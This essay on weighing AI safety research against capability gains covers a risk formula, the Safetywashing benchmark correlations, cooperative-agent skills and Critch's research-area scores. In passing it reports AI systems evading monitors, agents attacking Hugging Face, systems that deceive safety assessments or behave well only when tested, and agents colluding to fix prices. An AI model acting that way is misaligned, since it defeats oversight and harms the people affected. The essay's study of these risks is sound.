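Sandbrink and colleagues' main example is climate policy, where governments have deliberately advanced low-emission technologies. They find that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and that trying may be useful even after a harmful technology has spread widely. But prediction can be difficult. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course *Back-fire Risks* gives the example of seat belts, whose importance might have been hard to predict before the first car accidents. Incentives are also a problem, because customers pay for what a product can do for them and seldom for the safety of strangers. Nielsen (2024) therefore describes the task as aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, including its markets, with differential technology development.

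### A simple test

Suppose a project adds *s* units of safety and *c* units of capability. Each unit of safety lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by *a*, and each unit of capability raises it by *b*. The project changes the risk by

Δ*R* = *bc* − *as*.

If *a*, *b* and *c* are positive, the risk falls only when *s*/*c* is greater than *b*/*a*.

If *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.005, the threshold is 0.25. A project with *s* = 2 and *c* = 4 has a ratio of 0.5. It lowers risk by 0.04 through safety and raises it by 0.02 through capability, for a net fall of 0.02, or two percentage points. A project with *s* = 1 and *c* = 6 has a ratio of about 0.17. It lowers risk by 0.02 and raises it by 0.03, for a net rise of 0.01. The first project passes even though it adds twice as many units of capability as of safety, because in this invented example a unit of safety changes risk four times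 as much as a unit of capability.

Both *s* and *c* should include only what would not have happened without the project. If other researchers would soon have produced three of the first project's four units of capability, the project contributes only one unit and lowers risk by 0.035. Christiano used this kind of argument to defend his work on human feedback. But the same correction applies to safety, and applying it only to capability makes almost any project look good.

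People disagree even about whether *b* is positive. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and having it early would help with other threats, such as nanotechnology. On that view *b* could be negative, and extra capability would count in a project's favour. Soares, who thinks alignment needs decades of work that nobody can hurry, would make *b* large. People also disagree about *a*. If Critch is right that companies respond to better reliability mostly by releasing systems sooner, a unit of measured safety reduces risk by less than it seems to.

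Both values can change as technology develops. A method for controlling AI agents matters more once agents can do serious damage. Extra capability may become more dangerous as systems approach the point where people could lose control of them. If *b* rises from 0.005 to 0.015, the project with *s* = 2 and *c* = 4 goes from lowering risk by 0.02 to raising it by 0.02. The formula also assumes that each unit has the same effect as the last, which is reasonable only for small changes. In Soares's example, losing one year did no harm and losing a second was fatal, so no constant *b* could describe both losses.

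A single figure for capability can also hide important differences between capabilities. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* recommends speeding up helpful AI capabilities and warns about others, such as superintelligent agents with wide powers in the real world. *b* might be negative for skill at finding mistakes in safety research but large and positive for skill at evading monitors, in which case the test would need a separate term for each capability.

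### Avoiding capability gains altogether

Researchers could avoid much of the argument about *b* by choosing projects that add no capability. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) first ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, which they also call a safety-capabilities ratio. They then suggest a more cautious standard, that safety research should aim to avoid general capability gains, because greater intelligence can make a system better at both avoiding accidents and causing harm.

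The two standards can give different answers, because a project can improve a very poor ratio and still raise risk. Suppose the field so far has produced 10 units of safety and 100 of capability, a ratio of 0.1. The project with *s* = 1 and *c* = 6 moves the totals to 11 and 106, which improves the ratio to about 0.104. But with the original values of *a* and *b*, this project raises risk by 0.01. A project that adds safety and no capability lowers risk as long as *a* is positive.

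Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to apply the rule by measuring a method's effect on a safety goal and then on typical tests of general ability, such as recognising images or playing Atari games. Their example is anomaly detection, which helps a system notice unfamiliar inputs. Among ordinary image classifiers, more accurate ones tend to detect anomalies better. But some methods improve detection without making the classifier much more accurate, so they satisfy the rule.

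Much of their advice is to choose a narrower target. A researcher who wants truthful models could work on honesty or calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) instead of general accuracy. Training models on people's preferences about summaries and computer code tends to make the models cleverer, because people prefer clever assistants. A researcher could instead try to represent lasting human values such as friendship and knowledge.

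One objection to the rule is that it excludes useful work. With the original numbers, it forbids the project with *s* = 2 and *c* = 4, which lowers risk by 0.02. It allows a project that adds half a unit of safety and no capability, which lowers risk by only 0.01. Early research on human feedback would have been hard to justify under the rule, even for someone who thought its safety benefits were much larger than its harms.

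Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the related claim that researchers must advance capabilities to study some long-term safety problems. They answer that many important and neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to improve general ability and then study the results. This is persuasive for a student choosing among many good projects, but less so if the most important problem needs a new capability, or if waiting leaves too little time to solve it. They also reject the argument that a well-meaning organisation should race ahead of its competitors, because they doubt that anyone could reliably keep a large lead and think more safety research might be a better use of the resources.

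The rule can also be too lenient, because tests of general ability don't measure commercial effects. A method like the one behind InstructGPT could barely raise a model's score on a knowledge test and still attract customers, investment and competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the worry that safety work creates false confidence and leads to earlier deployment. They replied in 2022 that many companies still had no credible safety effort, but that people should guard against false confidence in future. That reply is weaker for companies that now publish a safety report with each major release.

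### Correlating safety tests with capability

Some safety problems may shrink as models become more capable, without any special effort. Hendrycks was also a co-author of Ren, Basart and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024), which looked for such problems by comparing many models. The title is their word for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

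1. They scored 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They then rescaled each test so that the models' average was 0 and the variance was 1.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that varied most from model to model. This single component captured about 71% of the variation in the scores, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, while the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.
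3. They ran the same models on each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score.

A Spearman correlation compares rankings. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models with no ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*<sup>2</sup> / (*n*(*n*<sup>2</sup> − 1)).

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them shift by one place between the rankings, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests. The capability tests in their paper had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They called any correlation below 40% low.

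| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Answers questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
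| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts people wrote to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

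Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined correlated closely with capability. They counted QuALITY and GPQA as safety benchmarks because researchers use them to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, but they did not behave better in adventure games and they flattered users more. Resistance to adversarial inputs correlated strongly with capability on ANLI but negatively on jailbreak tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which safety problems are separate from capability, and that researchers should measure the correlation.

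They also found that Google DeepMind had used BBQ, a test of social bias, against its designers' advice. BBQ includes ambiguous questions, where a biased model fills in missing facts with stereotypes, and clear questions for comparison. The company reported performance on the clear questions as a safety result for its Gemma models, although that performance had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

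These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and newer training methods could have changed the pattern. Ren and colleagues advised developers to recheck benchmarks regularly as methods such as refusal training spread. The sample was also small. If the 26 models are treated as independent, a standard approximation puts the true correlation for Discrim-Eval between about −6% and 64%, so it may not be below the 40% line. The real uncertainty is larger because models from the same family resemble each other. The high figures are more certain, with the same calculation giving a range of about 63% to 92% for ETHICS.

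### What a correlation can tell a researcher

A high correlation with capability can be a reason to work on something else, even when the problem matters. False medical beliefs hurt people, so it is useful for models to avoid them. But if more capable models reliably make fewer such mistakes, companies will reduce them simply by pursuing capability. In the formula, a specialist's *s* is then small because most of the safety would have arrived anyway. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain or grow worse as models improve. In their data, sycophancy was a better candidate for extra effort than common misconceptions because it got worse as models improved.

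This advice assumes that ordinary progress will solve the problem well enough and soon enough, but a correlation can't show that. If five increasingly capable models score 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54% on a safety test, the correlation between capability and safety score is 100%, but the best model still fails almost half the time. Ren and colleagues also looked at the slope, which is how much the safety score rises with capability. A researcher deciding whether to leave a problem alone would need to know the slope, the score that safety requires and how soon models will reach it.

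A correlation across models also doesn't show what effect a particular project has. If wealthy companies spend more on both capability and safety training, their models would do well on both kinds of test even if neither kind of training affected the other score. A project can also improve one part of a test whose correlation with capability comes from something else.

The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's stated probabilities are, is an example of this. It averages the squared difference between the probabilities and what turned out to be true, and a lower score is better. For a yes-or-no judgement where a model always states confidence *q* and is right with probability *p*, the expected score is

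(*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term of the Brier score measures miscalibration, and the second falls as a model becomes reliably right. Lower scores are better. If model A assigns 70% confidence to its answers and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. If model B assigns 99% confidence and is right 95% of the time, it is overconfident but scores about 0.05. Someone using Brier scores to compare calibration would therefore wrongly rank B above A. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between good Brier scores and accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first term.

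But a researcher could use the Brier score to compare two ways of calibrating model B. If a method lowers B's stated confidence from 99% to 95% without changing its answers, the score improves only because calibration has improved. The project improves safety without improving accuracy, despite the 95.5% correlation across models.

A low correlation between a safety benchmark and general capabilities does not prove that a project has no capability effects. More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, yet a method that made them resistant might persuade a bank to deploy a chatbot for its customers. A low correlation can also come from a benchmark that measures nothing useful, since random scores would have a correlation near zero.

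To estimate a project's effects, researchers can train copies of one model with and without the new method, then test both for safety and capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements could provide this estimate if researchers kept everything else the same. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep holding the model constant once a benchmark is popular, because using a stronger model is a tempting way to raise the score. They cite research on corrupted images, where early measures controlled for general ability but later work moved away from them. They prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design. Such benchmarks would make safetywashing harder, but someone deciding whether to publish a particular method would still need to compare models trained with and without it.

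Chen and colleagues did half of such an experiment when they disqualified alignment methods that damaged a model's general abilities. To estimate *c*, they would also have needed to look for methods that improved those abilities.

### Skills that help agents cooperate, collude and threaten

Estimating *s* and *c* is especially hard for research on groups of AI agents, because the same skill can count toward both. At the Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2022 seminar, *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that skills central to cooperation can also reduce social welfare. An agent that understands others can deceive and manipulate them more easily, and one that can commit to a peaceful agreement can also commit to a threat. They urged the foundation to look for "differential progress on cooperative intelligence" by improving skills that reliably increase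 social welfare.

A small game shows how commitment can help. Two companies' agents can each share data or withhold it. Each gains 3 if both share and 1 if both withhold. If only one shares, it gains nothing and the other gains 5. Whatever the other does, each agent gains more by withholding, so both withhold. But if agent A can commit to sharing exactly when agent B does, B gains 3 by sharing and 1 by withholding. Both then share, and their combined gain rises from 2 to 6.

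Suppose A threatens to crash B's servers unless B pays it 4. Carrying out the threat would cost A 1 and B 10. Without a way to commit, A would probably back down, so B can refuse. If A can bind itself to carry out the threat, B is better off paying. When both agents can bind themselves, each may hurry to commit first. If each locks in a demand for 7 out of 10 units, they can't both get what they want, and neither can back down.

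The foundation's course makes the same point about punishment, which agents need to uphold social norms but can also use for extortion. Nearly any ability to influence others can be used for good or harm, and a misaligned system with strong abilities of this kind would be much more dangerous than one without them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* raises the related concern that agents who cooperate well with each other can use that skill to exclude everyone else.

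Cooperation itself can also be harmful. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways that groups of agents fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Training that reduces the first two could increase the third. Suppose two sellers' agents agree to raise prices. Each seller gains 4, while 100 customers lose 0.1 each, so society is worse off by 2. A test that counted only the sellers' gains would record a success. According to the foundation's course, there is no clear technical line between cooperation and collusion, and in this example the distinction depends on whether the customers' losses are counted.

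Researchers who want to show differential progress would need to test agents before and after training, both in situations where everyone would gain from an agreement and in situations where the agents could profit by fixing prices, deceiving a weaker agent or making threats. A method that increased sharing by 20 percentage points and price-fixing by 15 would be hard to defend, whereas one that increased sharing and left the rest unchanged would be promising. Clifton and Martin presented only early work on defining and measuring cooperative intelligence. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since invited research on how far anyone can develop the beneficial skills separately from the harmful ones, so it evidently considers this an open question.

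One reply is that AI companies will develop these skills anyway because customers want agents that can negotiate and work in teams. In that case, cooperation researchers add little capability, and studying the skills early gives them a chance to discourage harmful uses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are evidence for the first claim, since they organised themselves without help from this research field. But this reply is a stronger argument for research that measures these skills or limits their misuse than for research that improves them.

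## Assessing a research agenda step by step

Once a method exists, a laboratory can measure its effects on safety and capability. But a student choosing a thesis topic or a funder choosing a programme has to decide earlier, when there is nothing to test and the eventual users are unknown. Critch and Krueger wrote a five-part template for this situation and applied it to their research directions, including one on AI systems whose stated confidence matches how often they are right.

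| Part of the template | What the researcher has to answer | Critch and Krueger's answer for confidence reports |
|---|---|---|
| Social analogue | What would this property look like in a person? | A salesman's promise of a 99% chance means little if only 65% of the investments he rated above 95% paid off |
| Scenario-driven motivation | Through what final chain of events could the work prevent extinction? | Developers could get a reliable estimate of whether a system is safe before releasing it, and an unsure system could shut down or act cautiously |
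| Instrumental motivation | Which other research directions would it help? | Work on systems that accept shutdown or repair, defer to people, or ask for human feedback when they most need it |
| Actionability | What existing work can people build on? | Published methods for representing uncertainty in neural networks |
| Side effects | How could the work make extinction more likely? | It could speed up AI development and then fail on near-prepotent systems, perhaps because they can plan to deceive the assessment |

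The social analogue only introduces the idea. Critch and Krueger warn that it applies to an AI system only to the extent that the system works on principles like a person's. The scenario is the most demanding part because the researcher has to name a decision, such as whether to release a system, and explain how the result would change it. A general claim, such as that well-calibrated systems are more trustworthy, isn't enough.

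Thinking about side effects can change how people carry out a project as well as whether they start it. One example is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software meets a specification. If researchers publish every automated safety check, developers can fix just the faults those checks detect, and a system that passes may still have others. Critch and Krueger conclude that when the stakes are very high, someone should always withhold certain checks from the designers and use them only to make the final decision on release.

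The template helps people find benefits and harms but not weigh them, because it has no step for estimating how likely the scenario is or how much of the work others would do anyway. Critch and Krueger call their method "highly rudimentary" and admit that the motivations for some directions may conflict. They think this leads at best to a hedged portfolio of approaches, but at worst people may have to stop some lines of work because of the harm they do to others.

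### Questionnaires and impact statements

Hendrycks and Mazeika, who argued that safety research should avoid capability gains, also wrote a questionnaire called an x-risk sheet. Researchers fill it in for a single paper, explaining how they expect the work to reduce existential risk and how it affects the balance between safety and general capabilities, including how it might bring dangerous AI closer. The capability questions are more direct than any in Critch and Krueger's template, where capability is one possible side effect among many. But the template covers a whole research direction, so it is better suited to harms that no single paper causes, such as people losing skills because they rely on machines.

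Conferences have tried a simpler approach, similar to what Hecht's group had proposed. By 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every submission to include a statement of its broader impacts, both negative and positive. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch welcomed this as a change of culture. Scientists applying for public money had long avoided mentioning that their work might make society worse, because they expected to lose the grant if they did. He thought funders were beginning to see this candour as a good sign.

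His evidence is about what researchers were willing to say. He also gave a rough impression of how people at NeurIPS responded when he raised existential risk. At least 30% accepted that the risk might be real, compared with roughly none six years earlier. But that group included people who just found the pace of AI crazy, and others who thought human extinction was inevitable and not worth resisting. Only a single-digit percentage wanted to do something about the risk. These figures come from people who were willing to discuss the subject with him, and the new requirement was too recent to have caused the change. They suggest that researchers can acknowledge a danger without changing what they work on.

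Another weakness of impact statements is that authors usually write them after finishing the research, when they have good reason to describe any harm as remote. To find out whether the statements change research, someone would have to compare the projects that people start, alter or abandon when conferences require statements and when they don't. Counting the statements, or the harms they mention, can't show this. An assessment is more likely to affect the research if a funder reads it before paying for the work.

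### Critch's scores for ten research areas

In his November 2020 post, Critch scored ten existing research areas on three measures. Helpfulness is how much good new contributions would do for existential safety, given that many people who use them will have other aims. Educational value is how much more effective a safety-minded researcher would become by learning about the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks is needed, so a fashionable area can still be neglected. He scored neglect for 2015 and 2020 and forecast it for 2030.

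| Research area | Simplest setting (people/AI systems) | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
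| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

All scores are out of 10, and "zero" means that the simplest case involves no human stakeholder.

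Many of the helpfulness scores depend on a guess about who will use the research. Preference learning, which includes the human-feedback methods behind ChatGPT, scored 1 because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers so they could sell them products and get them to click on ads. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by trial and error to act around one another, scored 2 because he expected companies to use it to run fleets of fast-moving machines. He thought the most promising part was getting separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive tasks, though machines that are good at this could also cooperate at people's expense.

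Human-robot interaction scored 6 partly because building robots for use around humans makes researchers think about real people's wishes and weaknesses. Critch would like most of the field to move into this area. Computational social choice studies how algorithms can combine many people's preferences into a group decision. It scored 7 because Critch thought society would need algorithms that govern other algorithms, and these must follow rules that many parties can accept. He thought it would be a terrible idea to leave future AI systems to work out those rules, because people would then be less able to check the answers.

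In assessing accountability research, Critch compared technology companies with drug companies. Most firms are not allowed to knowingly make a synthetic virus, and those with permission have to follow standard safety procedures and let outsiders audit them. In 2020, no similar rules applied to a technology company developing dangerous software in a private laboratory. Critch hoped that researchers who worked on holding AI systems accountable would come to demand accountability from the companies that own those systems. He gave the area a score of only 3 for educational value because there was so little technical work to learn from.

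A low helpfulness score can mean that a field has little effect, or that its potential harms offset its large potential benefits. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it makes decisions. Critch gave it a 3 because he thought it could be extremely helpful if people applied it to ethical problems, but that a better theory of human decisions might also help advertisers control public opinion. One reviewer of the post objected that the table doesn't separate areas like this from areas that do little good or harm. The difference matters when choosing a project, because a careful researcher may be able to get much of the benefit of a powerful but dangerous field, but can't make an irrelevant field useful by being careful.

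Neglect is also hard to reduce to one number. Critch gave human-robot interaction a neglect score of 4 for 2020 because he wanted so many people to join the field, but said he would have given it a 3 if he had judged it by its size.

We can multiply Critch's helpfulness and neglect scores, which he did not combine himself, to get a crude measure of where extra work would do most good. For 2020, accountability comes first with 56, followed by interpretability with 48 and computational social choice with 35. With the neglect forecasts for 2030 and the same helpfulness scores, accountability still leads with 40, but interpretability falls to 16, behind social choice (28), agent foundations (21) and human-robot interaction (18). The exact products mean little, since nobody knows whether a neglect score of 6 represents three times as much neglect as a score of 2. But interpretability's drop is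 large enough to matter to someone starting a doctorate, because a topic chosen for its neglect today may be much less neglected by the time the thesis is finished.

### Showing that a demand can be met

Critch values technical research mainly for its effect on what society can require of AI companies. He uses "governance demand" to mean social or political pressure on companies to make AI have, or avoid, some effect on society. For example, employees, voters or regulators may want a chatbot that treats people fairly, while customers may want a faster one. Critch cites Twitter's decision to maintain a civic integrity policy as a case of a company responding to such pressure.

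Research can then improve safety in several steps. Researchers anticipate a demand and publish methods for meeting it. Companies then find it harder to claim that the demand is impossible to meet, especially after one of them has met it. Legislators and professional bodies can then turn the demand into a standard and enforce it. Critch insists that researchers must not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, because people would stop believing demonstrations that a demand can be met.

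Daniel Filan, who had raised the problem of companies capturing their regulators, also worried about rules made by people who don't understand an activity and don't care about its legitimate uses. He thought many demands for accountability were likely to be unjust and to do very little for existential safety. He was frustrated that Critch seemed to favour existing demands in general, citing Critch's praise for the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. Critch replied that he valued the law because it had started a process in which governments decide what companies may do with data about people, and that later rules could improve on it. He valued research on fairness because people fight less when things are fairer. But he agreed with Filan that researchers should help to meet only legitimate demands.

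Any assessment that relies on Critch's route has to consider what would happen if a rule worked perfectly before considering whether research would make it easier to pass. Suppose a government requires every AI product to display a warning label. Researchers could easily show that companies can comply, and companies would, but it's hard to see how the label would make extinction less likely.

Koen Holtman, another commenter, questioned whether a lack of research holds regulation back. He had worked for a company that made medical equipment, some of it containing AI. Such companies have to document each step of development and quality control, and a regulator can inspect the records and keep a product off the market. Governments could apply the same measures to powerful AI systems without waiting for advances in interpretability, fairness or accountability research. For this reason, Holtman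 ranked all three areas lower than Critch did.

His example shows that governments can regulate how a company works without new science, but not that this would be enough. An inspector with perfect records could confirm that a company ran all the tests it promised, but the tests might still miss a system that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Research matters more for requirements about what a system will do than for requirements about paperwork.

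Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, used Critch's own route to defend the areas at the bottom of the table. He argued that most demands will be vague, such as that AI systems be fair. To meet one, developers have to work out which behaviour counts as fair, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does in unfamiliar conditions. The second step needs something very close to preference learning and the third needs robustness research, the two areas Critch scored 1. Shah expected the combination to work within a decade for demands such as that language systems not deceive people into thinking they are human.

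If both methods are necessary for meeting the demands Critch cares about, a helpfulness score of 1 is too low unless faster deployment does nearly as much harm as the methods do good. Critch could answer that companies will develop both methods anyway, but that concerns neglect, which he scored separately.

### How the forecasts look so far

Critch's forecasts for 2030 have several years to run, but some already look better than others. He predicted that preference learning would not be neglected at all, and training on human feedback has since become a normal part of making commercial chatbots. He also forecast zero neglect for multi-agent reinforcement learning, and companies now train models to work in teams. But Critch defined neglect by comparing progress with need, and Anderson's review found hardly any tests of how agents behave in groups. His forecast looks right for teaching agents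 to act together but much too optimistic for making them safe together.

The forecast of 2 for interpretability is harder to judge. Critch expected companies to invest in it because understanding their own systems would help them build products faster. Even if they have, the research may still fall short of what is needed. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater success at evading monitors in some tests would be less worrying if developers could reliably see its plans inside the network. One model's test results are weak evidence, but they suggest that the gap between research and need is wider than Critch predicted.

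The forecast of 5 for accountability may be about right, or the situation may still be somewhat worse. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders more access to a leading laboratory than Critch could have pointed to in 2020, but it did not cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training.

A survey of many specialists would be a better check than one person's impressions. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts in universities, industry and civil society to rate the areas they knew about from a list of 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security. They scored these areas from 1 to 5 for importance, meaning how likely an area was to significantly reduce harm from AI, and for tractability, meaning whether $10 million could produce significant progress.

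Neither rating measures neglect, so the survey can't confirm or refute Critch's forecasts. An area might be tractable because nobody has done the easy work yet, or because it already has many good teams that could use more money. But knowing an area's tractability is useful to a funder, and Critch's table has no column for it. He gave accountability 8 for helpfulness and 7 for neglect, but those scores would be a poor reason to spend $10 million on it if nobody knew how to use the money.

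O'Brien and colleagues told respondents to rate only areas in which they had personal expertise. This avoids uninformed answers, but people who have spent years on a subject may think it more important than others do. It also means fewer ratings per area. If each expert rated 20 areas, the average area would have about ten ratings. With a typical spread of one point between experts, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 0.9 points between two equally good areas. A ranking would help separate the top of the list from the bottom, but not choose between areas ranked close together.

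The survey's importance rating also differs from Critch's scores because it covers harm from AI in general, and its definition doesn't tell experts to subtract side effects. An area could rate highly for preventing everyday failures and still speed up a race towards systems that nobody can control. To test Critch's forecasts properly, someone would have to ask specialists how much progress each area has made and how much it needs, then compare their answers with spending and publications. These last two measures alone would show how active a field is, which Critch distinguished from how much it has achieved.

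### Whether distant effects are too hard to predict

All these methods rely on people foreseeing a result's effects several steps later, and experience with charity gives reason to doubt that they can. Malaria nets save children's lives, which may make the population larger, or smaller if parents have fewer children once they expect them to survive. Families that become richer may eat more meat, which harms farm animals. A more stable country may be a better partner in international agreements, or one more power that has to consent to them. These indirect effects could easily be larger than the direct one, and it is far from clear that they are good on balance.

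Suppose the nets do 10 units of direct good and their indirect effects follow a bell curve centred on zero. If the standard deviation of the indirect effects is 5 units, the chance that the nets do harm overall is about 2%. If the standard deviation is 100 units, the chance is 46%. The average result is 10 units of good in both cases, so buying nets remains reasonable, but in the second case nobody can be confident that they help.

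A long chain makes the direction of an effect uncertain even if each link is fairly predictable. Critch's first example has three links, from transparency to directing many systems, from there to control by groups of people, and from control to survival. Say we have an 80% chance of being right about whether each link helps or harms, and our errors are independent. We will be right about the whole chain if we make no errors or exactly two, since two reversals cancel out. The probability for *n* links is

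(1 + 0.6<sup>*n*</sup>) / 2,

which is about 61% for three links and 54% for five. After five steps, a careful forecaster does only slightly better than a coin.

This is a good reason for modesty, but not for doing nothing, because inaction and every alternative project have distant effects too. If unpredictable consequences always cancelled our reasons for acting, we couldn't even say that a murder makes the world worse, since the victim's absence will change the future in countless ways. The calculation instead favours work with fewer steps between the result and the benefit, and steps that people can observe along the way. Critch and Krueger accept that forecasting the effect of a research direction is very difficult, but think that researchers may still be able to steer it. For example, a team can't predict whether its tool will help to secure a treaty in ten years, but it can find out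 next year whether any inspector has used the tool, and change its plans if only advertisers have.

No field of AI research produces results that are safe whoever applies them. An assistant that does exactly what its user intends can write code for a dangerous AI system, and one that always tells the truth can answer the programmer's questions about it. *AI safety is not a model property* similarly argues that the safety of an individual model depends largely on where and how people use it. Someone with bad intentions can leave out the details that would reveal them. A request to list the weak points in a building's security could come from its owner or from a burglar, and the model may have no way of telling which.

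A technical assessment has to consider who will receive the result, but it can still recommend the work. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that people should feel free to study something because they need to understand it, without first proving that it will help the world. He sometimes rejects projects that would only speed up deployment, but mainly to find neglected ones rather than out of fear. In return, he asked researchers to support institutions that can make careful decisions about releasing powerful systems. This attitude is sensible for most projects, since one more paper on calibration, for example, is unlikely to determine whether humanity survives. It is less convincing for the rare result that nobody could take back, which is why Hobbhahn and Chan advised sharing major insights with a few trusted people first.

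### Interpretability, from first result to final use

Interpretability is a good subject for a full assessment because Critch rated it highly and its dangers are well known. The field includes several kinds of work. Critch, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, calls a system transparent if people can easily observe what happens inside it, explainable if someone can produce a useful account of a decision afterwards, and interpretable if its reasoning is clear without such an account. Assessors should state which of these a project aims for, because they can fail in different ways.

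The field falls under single/single comprehension, and progress in it can also help researchers who study several users or several systems. It can help people judge whether a system's stated confidence is honest, for instance by revealing a plan to deceive the people assessing its safety. Accountability research also depends on this progress, because investigators need to know why a system caused harm. But the field is also furthest from decisions that involve many people and many systems, and the benefit could be lost at any step in between.

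Interpretability could affect human survival in two scenarios. In the first, developers look inside a powerful system before release, find that it is misaligned and prepotent, and keep it switched off. Critch and Krueger compare this to tax authorities requiring companies to keep records so that outsiders can discover illegal activity. In the second, rival governments or companies distrust each other's AI because they can't see inside it. Critch thought that enabling agreements in such cases might be the most important use of interpretability, and he cited work in game theory in which partial transparency between players helps them cooperate.

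The first scenario has fewer steps and is easier to believe. It requires that the tool works and the developer acts on what it finds. The second also requires rivals to show each other their systems or trust an inspector, and neither rival will want to reveal military or commercial secrets. In the second scenario, a tool that could prove one fact about a system without exposing the rest would be more useful than one that revealed everything.

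Developers will almost certainly be the first to use the tools, because they own the models and can use the results to find faults in their products. Regulators, auditors and rival states will get access only if a law or an agreement grants it. Critch said that he might become less enthusiastic if all the work came to serve commercial or military ends. A team can make outside use more likely by designing tools that work in a short visit, without help from the people under inspection.

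The effect on capability can be direct, as when Anthropic's discovery of induction heads inspired new network designs. Critch and Krueger had a different worry, that better tools might let engineers build much more complex systems, which might then be too complex for the tools. We can describe the danger as a gap between the most complex system people can build and the most complex one they can check. Suppose engineers can build systems up to complexity 12 and check them up to 10. If new tools let them build up to 30 and check up to 20, the gap grows from 2 to 10, even though people understand more than before. If the tools let them build only up to 21, the gap shrinks to 1.

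Other things being equal, a tool that people use only to inspect finished systems is safer than one that guides design. The danger also depends on whether companies release systems they can't check. If they never did, the ability to build such systems would do little harm, but competition makes it risky to rely on their restraint.

Explanations can also mislead. Critch and Krueger discuss a method that produces explanations in ordinary language, some of which were plausible but didn't match how the system had reached its decision. If developers train a system to give explanations that people find convincing, they are in effect training it to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake. A false explanation could be worse than none, because it may lead an inspector to approve a release they would otherwise have delayed.

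The argument that this research is neglected has weakened since 2020. Linear interpolation between Critch's neglect scores of 6 for 2020 and 2 for 2030 gives about 3.6 for 2026, and companies have their own reasons to pay for debugging tools. They have less reason to pay for tools that would help a regulator stop a release, or for tests of whether an explanation is true. Extra work is therefore most valuable on research whose success would be inconvenient for the developer.

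Given these distinctions, interpretability still looks like a good choice, though a score of 8 for the whole field is probably too generous. Methods for checking explanations, detecting deception and supporting outside inspection deserve a high score. General tools for building better models faster probably don't, because companies will make them anyway and these tools are the most likely to widen the gap between what people can build and what they can check.

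Several discoveries would reverse the favourable part of this verdict, the most serious being that the tools fail on the most capable systems but still help engineers build them. Researchers can look for early signs of this by hiding known faults in increasingly large models and asking inspectors to find them with the tools. If inspectors found 90% of the faults in small models but 40% in the largest, and engineers were using the same tools to design the next generation, researchers should stop improving the tools for design and work on why they miss faults in large models.

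The verdict would also change if developers kept refusing outsiders access, since the benefits for accountability and treaties would disappear while the commercial benefits remained. It would change if inspectors given false but persuasive explanations approved dangerous systems more often than inspectors given no explanations. And if governments could get all the safety they needed from records and audits, as Holtman's example might suggest, interpretability would add little to existential safety, and even a small boost to capability could outweigh that benefit.
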